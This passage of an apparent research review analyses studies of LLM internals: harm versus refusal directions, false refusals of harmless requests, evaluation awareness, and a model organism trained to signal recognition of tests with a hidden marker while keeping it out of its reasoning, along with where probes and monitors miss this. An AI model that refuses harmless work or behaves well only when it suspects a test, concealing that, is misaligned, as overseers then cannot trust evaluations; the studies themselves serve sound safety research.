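Later work found more than one direction that can control refusal. According to *Minionese* (2026), a 2025 study by Wollschläger and colleagues found whole families of them. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that are unsafe, too vague or beyond the model's abilities. The directions differ, but steering with any of them changes the model's behaviour in much the same way. The kinds of refusal share a core of internal features and also have features of their own, which affect the style of the refusal. A monitor might therefore get some idea of the kind of refusal from its style.

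### Two positions in the prompt

Some of the chat template's markup comes after the user's message. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which is part of that markup. The model has processed the entire instruction at both positions, so the activations at either could encode anything in it.

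Zhao and colleagues used tuned versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, and sorted plainly worded requests by whether they were harmful and whether the model refused them. The requests that the model handled correctly formed two reference clusters, one of harmful requests it refused and one of harmless requests it answered. The researchers then measured which cluster the mishandled requests were closer to.

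| Mishandled request | Closer cluster at the end of the instruction | Closer cluster at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model answered | Harmful and refused | Harmless and answered |
| Harmless, but the model refused | Harmless and answered | Harmful and refused |

At the end of the instruction, activations tended to group by whether the request was harmful, but at the end of the prompt, a few tokens later, they tended to group by whether the model refused. The important case for monitoring is the second row of the table, where the model wrongly refuses a harmless request. Its activations resemble those for other harmless requests until the instruction ends, and then those for refused requests, but the text of the refusal shows no sign of the earlier resemblance.

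Zhao and colleagues call this first state the model's "belief" about harm, but they measure only which cluster it is closer to. They also tested the other markup tokens and three tokens before the end of the instruction. The last token of the instruction was the only position that sorted both mishandled groups by harm in all the models.

Zhao and colleagues point out that the clusters alone don't rule out another explanation. The activations at the end of the prompt might also encode harm, and the model might have misjudged these requests by that point. It would then refuse the harmless request because it had come to treat it as harmful.

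### A steering test

To rule this out, Zhao and colleagues compared a direction from each position. The harm direction, taken at the end of the instruction, runs from the centre of the harmless cluster to the centre of the harmful one. The refusal direction, taken at the end of the prompt, runs from answered requests to refused ones. In Llama 2, the cosine between them was only about 0.1, an angle of about 84°.

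Adding either direction to a harmless request made the models refuse it, so counting refusals could not distinguish the two directions. Zhao and colleagues therefore told the model what the user wanted, asked whether the request could cause harm, and instructed it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. This reverses the words' usual roles, since "Certainly" normally begins a helpful answer and "No" a refusal.

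| What the user wants | No steering | Steering with the harm direction | Adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| To make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| To make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

Steering with the harm direction changed the answer to match the new level of harm, even when this meant replacing a refusal word with an agreeable one. The refusal direction pushed the model towards "No" whatever the request was. The explanation based on misjudgement does not predict this difference.

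The test is less conclusive about whether the refusal direction affects the judgement of harm. Zhao and colleagues infer that it does not from the unchanged "No" about the cake. But if the direction itself makes "No" more likely, it could hide a small increase in judged harm. Answering "No" to a question is also different from declining to answer it. The direction may encode a preference for certain words more than a decision not to help, and Zhao and colleagues describe it as mostly a surface-level signal.

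Steering experiments on Olmo 3 also suggest that harm is only one of several inputs to refusal. In *harmfulness directions in olmo 1*, Maruyama and Pace steered the Instruct model along harm directions. Without steering, the model refused about 31% of a mixed set of requests. Steering towards harm raised refusals to nearly 100% in some settings, but steering away from harm lowered them only modestly.

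### Harm or wording

Probes for harm may detect only surface cues in the prompt, as Laubrock's authorship probes did. Maruyama and Pace trained probes on 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3, from the start of base training to the final Instruct model. The probes already had a high AUROC near the start, before the model could have learned anything about harm. When a language model reworded the test prompts, the early scores for some kinds of harm fell from about 0.9 to 0.6–0.8. They came close to chance only when the harmless prompts were copies of the harmful ones with the harmful content replaced.

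Llorente-Saguer (2026) noticed in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* that the prompts in a popular harmful dataset all ended in a full stop, while those in the harmless dataset mostly didn't. A classifier using only the final punctuation separated the two datasets with an AUROC above 0.99.

Wording is less likely to explain the key result of Zhao and colleagues. Harmless requests that a model refuses often contain an alarming word, as the exam question does. Yet the activations at the end of these instructions were closer to the harmless cluster than to the harmful one, which should not have happened if they reflected only such words. Llorente-Saguer also removed the punctuation and tested the probes on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones. The average AUROC against these prompts was at least 0.975.

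### Before and after post-training

Zhao and colleagues tested only tuned models, so they cannot tell whether post-training separated harm from refusal. Llorente-Saguer fills part of this gap by testing the base and tuned versions of four small models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with up to 1.3 billion parameters, and some larger Qwen models. The AUROC of the best probes varied by no more than 0.013 within each family and was at least 0.97 in every model. Probes worked equally well, to within 0.003, in versions that no longer refuse, so the harm signal can persist without the refusal.

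In Gemma 3, the harm signal remained after instruction tuning, but its direction turned by 73°, compared with 17° to 39° in the other families. At a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless requests, a probe trained on the base model detected only 17.5% of harmful requests in the tuned model, while a new probe trained on the tuned model detected 75.1%.

Maruyama and Pace used a separate direction for each of seven kinds of harm, such as violence, financial crime and privacy violations. In Olmo 3, the largest late shift in the harm directions came between the base model and SFT, and DPO and reinforcement learning then changed them little. During SFT, the directions for privacy and hate speech moved somewhat closer to the general harm direction, but the seven directions did not merge.

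These probes show that the tuned models encode harm, but not that the models use this signal. In tuned models, Llorente-Saguer found two harm directions about 73° apart in the same layer, one with probes that combined all tokens and the other with probes that used only the last token. Removing the last-token direction hardly affected the probes that combined all tokens.

Probes at the end of the prompt were also the best at detecting harm, with an average AUROC of 0.993. This position could still encode refusal. Tuned models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so a refusal signal would also separate the two sets well. Only harmful requests that the model answers, or harmless ones that it refuses, can show whether a probe detects harm or refusal.

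### A detector built on the harm signal

Zhao and colleagues used the clusters at the end of the instruction to build a detector called Latent Guard. They compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate model with 8 billion parameters that Meta trained to recognise unsafe requests. On one set of harmful requests that Qwen2 had failed to refuse, Latent Guard recognised 75% as harmful and Llama Guard recognised 17.8%. Latent Guard was also better at recognising harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused.

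On standard collections of plainly worded requests, Llorente-Saguer found the opposite order.

| | AUROC | Harmful requests caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard | 0.959 | 57.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.994 | 93.2% |

The harm signal therefore seems most useful when the model's response is wrong, which is also when it matters most for monitoring. A separate classifier does better on ordinary requests.

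A detector with an AUROC of 0.959 can also raise mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. If 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful, a detector with Latent Guard's results would catch about 58 of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms.

### Repetitive safety data

Liu, Zhou and colleagues give a reason to suspect that the internal distinction can shrink. They examined three sets of about 100,000 safety examples, most of which pair an unsafe prompt with a standard refusal, and compared the answers with 100,000 general ones. Entropy here measures how varied the tokens are across a whole dataset. The second row of the table gives the share of distinct two-word sequences.

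| | WildJailbreak | Tülu 3 safety data | WildGuardMix | General data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the answers | 9.18 | 10.05 | 11.11 | 12.05 |
| Distinct two-word sequences | 4.8% | 10.3% | 15.2% | 20.5% |

The other two sets are considerably more varied than WildJailbreak, but the abstract gives the WildJailbreak figures as if they described safety data in general. If the entropies are in bits, as their size suggests, the general answers use about seven times as many effective tokens as the WildJailbreak answers.

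Liu, Zhou and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on 100,000 examples, varying the share of safety data between runs. They built a tool, FlowLens, that pools the last-token activations from all layers and finds the directions along which they vary most. They report that more safety data concentrates the variance along a few of these directions. The rate of false refusals on XSTest rose from 63% with no safety data to 84% with 40% safety data and 97% with only safety data.

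If a model's activations vary along fewer directions, harmless and harmful requests may become harder to distinguish. The model would then refuse the exam question because its activations would no longer separate the question from a threat. A probe trained on those activations would fail to distinguish the two, as would someone reading only the refusals.

However, the study doesn't establish this. Liu, Zhou and colleagues did not measure how well harmful and harmless requests could be told apart, and experiments on small transformers by Li, Zheng and colleagues showed that variance is a poor guide to that. The score Liu, Zhou and colleagues report for each share of safety data is the cosine between one main direction in the model and the same direction in the model without safety data. It fell from 1 to 0.85 at 40%, which means the direction turned by about 32°, but it doesn't measure concentration.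 The false refusal rates are also puzzling, because a model that has seen no safety examples should not refuse 63% of harmless requests. Liu, Zhou and colleagues define the figure as the "precision" of rejecting harmless prompts, which may not be a simple rate.

Their fix adds a second term to the SFT loss. If σ₁², σ₂² and so on are the variances along the main directions of the middle-layer activations, in descending order, the term is

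L = −(σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (sum of all σ²),

multiplied by a weight. On Llama 3.2 1B, this raised the score on XSTest from 51% to 86%, where a higher score means fewer false refusals. The score on HarmBench, a safety test, rose from 74% to 84%, and general knowledge and grade-school maths stayed about the same.

According to the abstract, the new term penalises concentrated variance. The printed formula instead encourages it, because training lowers the loss and L is lowest when the first k directions hold all the variance. If Liu, Zhou and colleagues used the formula as printed, false refusals fell while training encouraged variance to concentrate. Concentration is then unlikely to cause false refusals, although the fix may still work for another reason.

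Running Zhao and colleagues' cluster test on this series of models would give a more direct answer. The two states would be merging if refused harmless requests moved closer to the harmful cluster, measured at the end of the instruction, as the share of safety data rose. For now, the evidence that they stay distinct is stronger.

### "Unknown" as an answer

Abstention can hide internal differences in the same way as refusal. *Bias Similarity Measurement* (Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr, 2026) tested 30 models from the Llama, Gemma, GPT and Gemini families on more than a million prompts about social groups. One of its tests, BBQ, describes a situation, asks which of two people did something, and offers both people and "unknown" as answers. When the description doesn't give enough information to tell, "unknown" is correct.

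Jeong and colleagues counted how often a biased answer from the base model became "unknown" in the tuned version on BBQ, a bias test that includes "unknown" as an option. This happened more than half the time on some topics in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 12B. On UnQover, where the only possible answers are the two people in the question, tuned models that had looked neutral on BBQ showed stereotyped preferences again, especially the small ones. GPT-4o mini often abstained on BBQ but leaned towards women when it had to choose.

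Abstention can make the remaining answers more biased. Suppose a base model gives 60 stereotyped answers and 40 that go against the stereotype. If tuning changes 20 of the first group and 30 of the second to "unknown", only 50 answers still name a person, and 80% of those are stereotyped, up from 60%. Something similar happened in Llama 3.2 3B, where tuning raised the average bias score on open questions from 12.0 to 15.7, on a scale where 0 is neutral and 100 is fully stereotyped.

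Jeong and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning mainly adds abstention and leaves the internal representations largely unchanged. They compared the representations using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether prompts with similar representations in one model also have similar representations in the other. A score of 1 means the patterns of similarity match exactly. For five pairs of base and tuned models, the average scores at matching layers were between 0.94 and 0.99, and the later layers changed more.

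The forced choices support this conclusion better than CKA does. CKA gives the most weight to high-variance directions, so a small distinction could disappear without changing the score much. When the models are forced to choose in UnQover, their stereotyped preferences return, which is more direct evidence that they still have leanings that the answer "unknown" conceals.

An abstention doesn't prove that a model is unsure, either. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that models abstained on 34.5% of answerable questions in one experiment. They abstained more often on questions without a known answer, so abstention still carried some information. In the smaller Gemma models, instruction tuning raised both accuracy and the rate of abstention, so a simple lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain the increase in abstentions.

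### What a monitor can infer from a refusal

A refusal makes it more likely that the model judged the request harmful, but how much more likely depends on how often the model refuses requests it judges harmless. Suppose a model judges 100 of 1,000 requests harmful, and refuses 95% of those and 5% of the rest. It then refuses 95 requests it judges harmful and 45 it judges harmless, so a monitor that infers a judgement of harm from each refusal is correct for 68% of refusals. If further safety training raises the refusal rate for requests the model judges harmless from 5% to 20% without changing its judgements, the monitor is correct for only 35% of refusals. The mutual information between the model's response and its judgement falls from 0.30 to 0.17 bits.

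The monitor cannot tell from a stock phrase which refusals are mistaken. Seeing the prompt helps it judge whether the request was harmful, but not how the model classified the request. That classification matters to a developer correcting false refusals, because a model that classifies the exam question as a threat needs to learn what the question means, while a model that already classifies it as harmless needs to learn to act on that classification.

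Developers could also train models so that the two signals agree. *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that couples the harm and refusal directions to make models safer. If the coupling also holds for harmless requests, a refusal would be better evidence of how the model judged the request.

A monitor that can ask a second question may not need the activations. In the steering test, the unsteered models distinguished the cake from the bomb when they were asked about harm and did not have to decide whether to help. The same question could expose a mistaken refusal, as UnQover exposed leanings behind "unknown". But the answer is still output from a tuned model, so the monitor would first have to compare it with a probe on requests the model had wrongly refused.

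## Tested or deployed: what models represent and what they say

A stock refusal can hide how a model judged a request. A model may also judge whether it is talking to a real user or taking a safety test. Researchers call the ability to tell the two apart "evaluation awareness". Developers assume that models will behave the same way after release as they do in tests, but a model that recognises tests could behave well only during them.

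A model's text can reveal this awareness in two ways. The model may identify a test when someone asks, or it may raise the possibility unprompted, which researchers call verbalisation. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) measures only the first, as a capability, and not how inclined models are to consider the question on their own. The two can move in opposite directions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites the UK AI Security Institute's tests of two Claude models. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, against 12.5% for the older Opus 4.5. But it mentioned being evaluated unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%, so counting these remarks alone would suggest that the newer model noticed fewer tests.

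### A probe and a judge

Heidari and colleagues compared the activations of six open models, with 7 to 49 billion parameters, with what the models verbalised. They built a probe from 16 pairs of "real user" and "AI evaluator" prompts and tested it on two datasets that were not used to build it: WildChat, which contains real conversations with ChatGPT, and MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie. At the best layer, the probe distinguished WildChat from MASK with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model, while random directions stayed near 0.5.

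Results at other layers were weaker. Several layers scored below 0.5, especially in the Olmo models. In Nemotron, the largest model, the probe reached about 0.8 in the earliest layers and then fell to chance. When the researchers averaged over all the prompt's tokens, Nemotron's middle layers separated the collections the wrong way round, with an AUROC of about 0.3.

To measure verbalisation, GPT-5.4 scored three answers to each of 1,000 MASK prompts for signs that the model knew it was being tested. A score of 0 means no sign of awareness, 1 a weak hint, 2 an explicit statement, and 3 that the model changed its answer because it thought it was being tested. In every model, at least 93.9% of the answers scored 0. GPT-5.4 was told to choose the lower score when in doubt, so the measured rates of verbalisation are lower bounds.

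Heidari and colleagues then checked whether the prompts that the probe scored as most like tests were also the ones that drew remarks from the models. They used mutual information and rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the prompts in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. The correlation stayed below 0.19 in absolute value and the mutual information below 0.04 nats, in every model and at every layer. They conclude that the internal signal rarely matches what the model expresses.

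### How rare remarks limit the statistics

Those numbers sound very low, but they could not have been high. The mutual information between two quantities can't exceed the entropy of either one:

I(probe score; judge's score) ≤ entropy(judge's score).

If nearly every answer scores 0, the judge's score has little entropy, and even a perfect probe would share little information with it. The rank correlation has a similar limit. If a share p of the answers contains a remark, and all remarks count equally, then

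rank correlation ≈ (2 × AUROC − 1) × √(3p(1 − p)),

where AUROC is how well the probe picks out the answers with remarks. The table applies both limits to the score distributions that Heidari and colleagues report.

| | Answers scored above 0 | Highest possible mutual information (nats) | Highest possible rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-32B | 6.1% | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.4% | 0.22 | 0.39 |
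| Qwen3-32B | 5.3% | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Olmo3-7B | 3.2% | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| Gemma4-31B | 1.3% | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Nemotron3-49B | 0.2% | 0.014 | 0.07 |

Only five of Nemotron's 3,000 answers scored above 0. A probe that picked out exactly those five would still have fallen well below both reported bounds, so the low values are not evidence of a disconnect in that model.

For Olmo3-32B, the ceiling on mutual information is about six times the highest value in the study. A strong link could therefore still show up in that model even though remarks are rare, but their rarity makes a moderate link look negligible. The highest correlation in any model was 0.188, for Qwen3-32B. By the formula above, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.74, roughly what the probe achieves when separating MASK from WildChat. If the probe scores follow bell curves, the mutual information at that AUROC would be only about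 0.02 nats.

The comparison with random directions is better evidence for the disconnect. In all six models, the probe's highest mutual information was within about 0.006 nats of the highest value for a random direction. In four of them, the probe's highest correlation was below the highest for a random direction. Even for Qwen3-32B, random directions reached 0.134, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.67.

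Random directions do so well partly because each figure is the best of many layers, which inflates it. MASK also mixes six kinds of prompt, and remarks may be more common in some kinds than in others. The examples that Heidari and colleagues print, in which a model writes that the user may be testing it, all come from prompts where the model is asked to confirm an earlier denial. If remarks are more common in these prompts, any direction that separates them from the rest would predict remarks, even if it has nothing to do with evaluation.

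The result is also limited because all 1,000 prompts were tests. The probe can distinguish MASK prompts from WildChat prompts, but here it had to predict differences within MASK, where prompts may hardly differ in what the probe measures. A fairer experiment would give the model matched requests with and without signs of a test, and compare the change in probe score with the change in the model's remarks.

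Heidari and colleagues also tried a second judge with a scale from 0 to 100 and a much looser rubric. It scored 57 to 67% of the answers from the post-trained Olmo models above 0, which raises the ceiling on mutual information to more than 0.6 nats. The probe still did no better than a random direction. But this judge mostly gave high scores to answers that weren't about being tested. For example, it gave 98 to a model that was working out how to present a technical fault as scheduled maintenance, as its instructions required. Among 80 answers that the strict judge had scored 0 and the loose one at least 75, only four explicitly mentioned evaluation.

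Steering the activations towards the evaluation side of the direction raised the average judge score by up to about 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. A strong enough signal along this direction can therefore produce remarks, but this doesn't show that the few remarks in unsteered answers came from it. The result is compatible with the weak correlations, since steering can push activations much further than they vary between prompts.

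### Probes that recognise the format of a test

Even the AUROC of 0.7 may not measure evaluation awareness, because MASK and WildChat prompts also differ in topic, style and length. Heidari and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that surface features are unlikely to dominate a direction built from pairs with matched wording. The matched wording is a good reason to prefer their probe to one trained on whole benchmarks, but a direction built from such pairs can still respond to style when the test prompts differ in it.

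Devbunova (2026) showed in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* that a probe trained on whole benchmarks can go wrong by learning to recognise a benchmark's layout. She trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to separate benchmark questions from the opening messages of real chats, matched for length. She then had another model rewrite the chat messages as multiple-choice or structured word problems, and the probe classified 94.5% of them as evaluation. When the rewriting changed only the tone, to formal academic prose, the probe classified almost none as evaluation.

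Devbunova also trained a probe on both contexts in both formats. It misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten requests, and she concludes that it had learned the underlying concept. That conclusion is too strong, because the probe could have succeeded by recognising where each prompt came from. All her user requests came from one collection of chats, while the evaluation prompts came from three benchmarks and a dialogue dataset, and she tested the probe on prompts from the same sources.

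The 16-pair method does somewhat better. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) built a similar probe from contrasting prompts and applied it to Devbunova's prompts in ten Gemma models. The best layers scored between 0.63 and 0.75. But the average over all layers was close to 0.5, so part of that result probably comes from choosing the best layer.

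Another of their experiments shows that a probe for the source of a prompt can be mistaken for a probe of the model's state. They added a sentence saying that Gemma 2 9B was being tested, then asked the model to classify prompts as testing or deployment. Its accuracy fell from 57.5% to 42.7%, while a probe still separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.99. Accuracy on the test prompts rose, so the fall came entirely from deployment prompts that the model now classified as tests, in line with the added sentence. Nayan and colleagues conclude that the rewriting destroyed the answer and left the representation intact. But if the model accepted the added sentence, it was in the "tested" state for both sets, and the probe detected where the prompts came from.

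### Through the stages of Olmo 3

The distinction between test and chat prompts already exists in the Olmo 3 base models. Heidari and colleagues found that the probe's AUROC rose clearly with SFT and changed little afterwards. They also built a new probe direction at each stage of the Think lineage. The directions after SFT, after DPO and in the final model had cosines of at least 0.998 with one another, or angles of less than 4°. Their cosine with the base model's direction was only 0.72 in the 7B model and 0.83 in the 32B model, or about 44° and 34°.

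The researchers take this as a sign that SFT shapes the representation of evaluation awareness. SFT clearly rotated the direction, but the direction's stability afterwards may have little to do with evaluation. Qi and colleagues found that DPO and reinforcement learning changed the weights of Olmo 3 Think far less than SFT did, so most directions in the model would probably look stable after such small updates.

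The strengthening at SFT doesn't seem general either. Nayan and colleagues probed 11 pairs of base and tuned Gemma, Llama and Qwen models on a set of questions about whether a prompt comes from testing or deployment. The average best-layer AUROC was 0.725 for the base models and 0.723 for the tuned ones, and tuning raised the score in only four pairs.

Remarks about being tested became more common during the training of Olmo 3. Heidari and colleagues measured this twice on MASK prompts. One measurement used three sampled answers of up to 1,024 tokens. The other, a baseline for steering, used a single answer of up to 2,048 tokens, generated by always choosing the most probable token. The table shows the share of answers that scored above 0.

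| | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Final Think model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, three sampled answers | 0.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| 7B, single longer answer | 0.3% | 4.2% | 4.1% | 6.5% |
| 32B, three sampled answers | 0.9% | 3.4% | 3.8% | 6.1% |
| 32B, single longer answer | 0.9% | 3.8% | 4.1% | 5.4% |

The rise at SFT appears in all four rows. Part of it may come from the format, because the base models answered directly and the later ones wrote out their reasoning first. A model that already represented the distinction might start to mention it only because it could now write about the user's motives before answering.

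This rise also raises the upper limit on mutual information, which for the 32B model goes from 0.06 nats at the base stage to 0.24 in the final model. Heidari and colleagues found that the link between probe and judge grew over training by about 0.005 to 0.015 nats relative to random directions. They consider this increase small, and some of it may only reflect the larger number of remarks.

### Why another study saw a fall at DPO

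*Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026), which Heidari and colleagues cite, found a more pronounced pattern. Verbalisation was negligible during pretraining, rose substantially with SFT, fell with DPO and rose again with RLVR. Heidari and colleagues also mention Aranguri and Bloom's finding that extending only the RLVR stage of Olmo 3 roughly doubled verbalisation.

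The two studies' results match for SFT and broadly match for the last stage. They differ for DPO, where Heidari and colleagues saw a clear drop in only one of four comparisons, from 3.7% to 2.5%.

The prompts are the most likely reason. Bharadwaj and Kirk used harmful requests and jailbreak attempts, which often lead a reasoning model to raise the possibility that someone is testing its limits. MASK mostly gives the model a role and a reason to lie, so such remarks are rarer and a fall in their rate is harder to detect. Bharadwaj and Kirk's judge also counted any passage in the written reasoning that considered a possible evaluation, while Heidari and colleagues' judge had to choose the lower rating when in doubt. The 1,024-token limit could also have cut off reasoning before a remark appeared. The 7B Think model's rate doubled with longer answers, which fits this explanation, but the change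 in sampling may have contributed, and the 32B model's rate fell.

The training data explain the rise at SFT well. Bharadwaj and Kirk found remarks about evaluation in 21% of the SFT example answers to 6,735 safety prompts that appear in both the SFT and DPO data. A model trained to reproduce those answers will learn to make such remarks.

The fall after DPO is harder to explain. On the same prompts, remarks appeared in 8% of the chosen answers and 1.6% of the rejected ones. Bharadwaj and Kirk suggest that the model made fewer remarks because 8% is still much lower than 21%. But DPO trains on the difference between the two answers in a pair. If remarks occur independently in each answer, only the chosen answer contains one in 7.9% of pairs (0.08 × 0.984), and only the rejected answer does in 1.5% (0.016 × 0.92). The ratio is about five to one in favour of remarks, so DPO should have made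 them more common if the answers had differed in no other way. But they differ in many other ways, and training on those differences may have reduced remarks as a side effect. Nobody has yet tested which difference was responsible.

### When someone asks

Nayan and colleagues asked 37 open models with up to 32 billion parameters to classify chat transcripts as evaluation or deployment. Instruction tuning raised the AUROC of the models' answers by 0.05 to 0.17 within a family, with the largest gain in Gemma 2 9B. Model size mattered much less, with a tenfold increase in parameters adding about 0.07. Probe scores for base and tuned models were about equal on average, so the models probably represented the distinction before tuning, and tuning made their answers reflect it better instead of hiding it.

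However, much of what the models learned to express was the prompt's format. On Devbunova's prompts, where format and context vary separately, the tuned Gemma 2 9B's score fell from 0.676 to 0.508 and the tuned Llama 3.1 8B's from 0.644 to 0.491. The best of the 32 models tested reached only 0.622. A monitor that relied on these models' answers about whether they were being tested would mostly detect whether the prompt looked like a benchmark.

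### A model trained not to mention tests

Donnelly and colleagues removed the remarks on purpose. They turned Qwen3.5-27B into a model organism, which is a model trained to have some property so that researchers can study it. They trained it to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, without mentioning evaluation in its reasoning. Anyone who knows what the sign means can use it to label each prompt by whether the model recognised it as an evaluation.

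The marker does appear more often when the model is told it is being evaluated. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it appeared in 5.0% of answers by default and 94.3% when the system prompt said the model was being evaluated. When the system prompt denied this, the rate fell below 1% on every benchmark where the researchers varied the system prompt. But the marker captures only one kind of recognition. It appeared in 72% of answers to prompts that the starting model had described as test questions, but in only 11% of answers where the starting model had suspected the user of wanting to test it.

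The training removed most of the remarks. Across 16 sets of prompts, the share of reasoning passages that described the prompt as a test question fell from 10.1% to 3.4%, and the share that attributed an intention to evaluate fell from 8.8% to 0.3%. The remaining remarks were informative but rare. In the sample that a judge model read, the marker appeared in 78% of the cases where the reasoning mentioned a test question and in 19% of the others. But these remarks accompanied only 93 of the 714 markers, so their presence is a poor detector, with an AUROC of 0.56. Although the association is clear, the mutual information between remark and marker is only about 0.03 nats, below the 0.04 nats that Heidari and colleagues describe as weak.

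The researchers then tried to predict the marker from activations, using three kinds of tool that had no information about the code. They built ten probes on the starting model. They also used the Jacobian Lens, which translates an activation into the words it makes more likely, and an Activation Oracle, a copy of the model trained to answer questions about an activation. The table gives the AUROC just before the model began to reason.

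| | WildChat | BBH | EvalAwareBench | Triggers | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-pair probe | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Best of ten probes | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Best Jacobian Lens score | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Best Activation Oracle score | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.63 |

The results on BBH, a set of reasoning problems, should carry little weight because its prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the marker with an AUROC of 0.973. Without BBH, the medians in the last three rows drop to 0.53, 0.66 and 0.56. Even these figures are biased upward, because the researchers picked the best scores after seeing the results.

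The first row is directly relevant to the work of Heidari and colleagues, who took their 16 pairs from the same earlier study by Hua and colleagues. A probe of this kind can separate test prompts from chats and still fail to predict which prompts a model treats as tests. Steering with the probe worked here too. Pushing the activations towards evaluation raised the marker rate on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%, and pushing them in the opposite direction lowered it to 0.2%.

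The activations may still have contained the information that the tools missed. The marker usually stayed the same when the researchers resampled the answer, so the prompt largely determined it, and the activations carry the prompt. The tools may have failed because they were built on the starting model, whose features may not play the same role after further training. In Gemma 3, Llorente-Saguer's old harm probe missed most of the harmful requests that a new one caught. A new probe trained on the marker might do much better, but ordinary models have no such marker for training a monitor.

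Behaviour can also reveal that a model recognises a test when its reasoning doesn't mention one. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, studied models trained to add type hints (optional notes about the kind of data a program handles) more often in tests than in deployment. They resampled the reasoning of a Nemotron model until a detector found no mention of evaluation, and the rate of type hints was still 7.0% higher in tests. In a smaller Qwen3.5 model, the gap was 65.3%. Someone monitoring the model could find such a gap by comparing code from matched prompts, without access to the activations, but they would first need to know which habit to look for.

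## Injected concepts and emotion vectors: states set by the experimenter

Researchers who study uncertainty, harm or evaluation awareness have to infer a model's state from the prompt or its behaviour, and either can mislead them. Some experiments avoid this problem by steering the model with a vector that represents a concept or an emotion. The researchers then know the state because they set it. The prompt stays the same, so any systematic difference between the answers must come from the vector. However, a state created this way may not resemble one that arises without steering.

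### Asking a model about an injected thought

In 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic used this method to test whether models can report on their own activations. In the prompt, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so on half the trials, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, with almost no false alarms.

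In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues repeated the test on open models, mainly Gemma 3 27B, so they could compare versions from before and after post-training. To build the vector for "bread", they recorded the activations at the end of the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 100 unrelated words. They multiplied this vector by one, two, four or eight and added it to the activations at layer 37 of 62. They then used a language model to check whether each answer claimed to detect something.

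The last two columns of the table follow from the first two, if half the trials contain an injection.

| Gemma 3 27B | "Yes" with injection | "Yes" without injection | Chance that two answers in the same state differ | Information about the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | about 40% | 42.3% | 48% | 0 bits |
| Tuned, strength 2 | 10.8% | 0% | 10% | 0.06 bits |
| Tuned, strength 4 | 38.2% | 0% | 24% | 0.22 bits |
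| Tuned, refusal direction removed, strength 2 | 63.8% | 7.3% | 30% | 0.28 bits |

The base model reported detecting a thought about as often without an injection as with one, so a monitor could not use its answers to tell whether a thought had been injected. The tuned model's answers varied less within each state but revealed more about which state it was in. At injection strength 4, it reported a thought after injections about as often as the base model did, so post-training improved the answers mostly by removing false alarms.

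The chat format doesn't explain this difference. The base model received the conversation as plain text, but the tuned model still gave no false alarms when Macar and colleagues left out the chat template. Some concepts were much easier to detect than others. Of 500 concepts injected at strength 4, the tuned model detected 55 at least 90% of the time and never detected 63 others.

### Olmo 3.1 from SFT to DPO

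The same researchers ran the test on each training stage of Olmo 3.1 32B. The base model and the SFT checkpoint both gave many false alarms, which fell to almost zero only after DPO. To find out which aspect of DPO mattered, they trained the SFT checkpoint further in several ways, always on the same 5,000 preference pairs.

| Olmo 3.1 32B, strength 4 | True minus false positives (points) |
|---|---|
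| Official SFT checkpoint | −11.5 |
| Official DPO checkpoint | +9.8 |
| SFT checkpoint + DPO | +14.4 |
| SFT checkpoint + DPO without a reference model | +12.8 |
| SFT checkpoint + DPO with randomly swapped pairs | +0.6 |
| SFT checkpoint + DPO with all pairs reversed | −21.8 |
| SFT checkpoint + more SFT on the preferred answers | −13.5 |

Training on the preferred answers alone didn't help, so the model has to learn from the contrast between better and worse answers. The subject of the pairs hardly mattered. Mathematics pairs alone added 7.8 points and multilingual pairs alone added 14.9, although neither kind would teach a model much about injected thoughts. So the ability to answer this question correctly seems to be a side effect of preference training, though Macar and colleagues did not identify how it arises.

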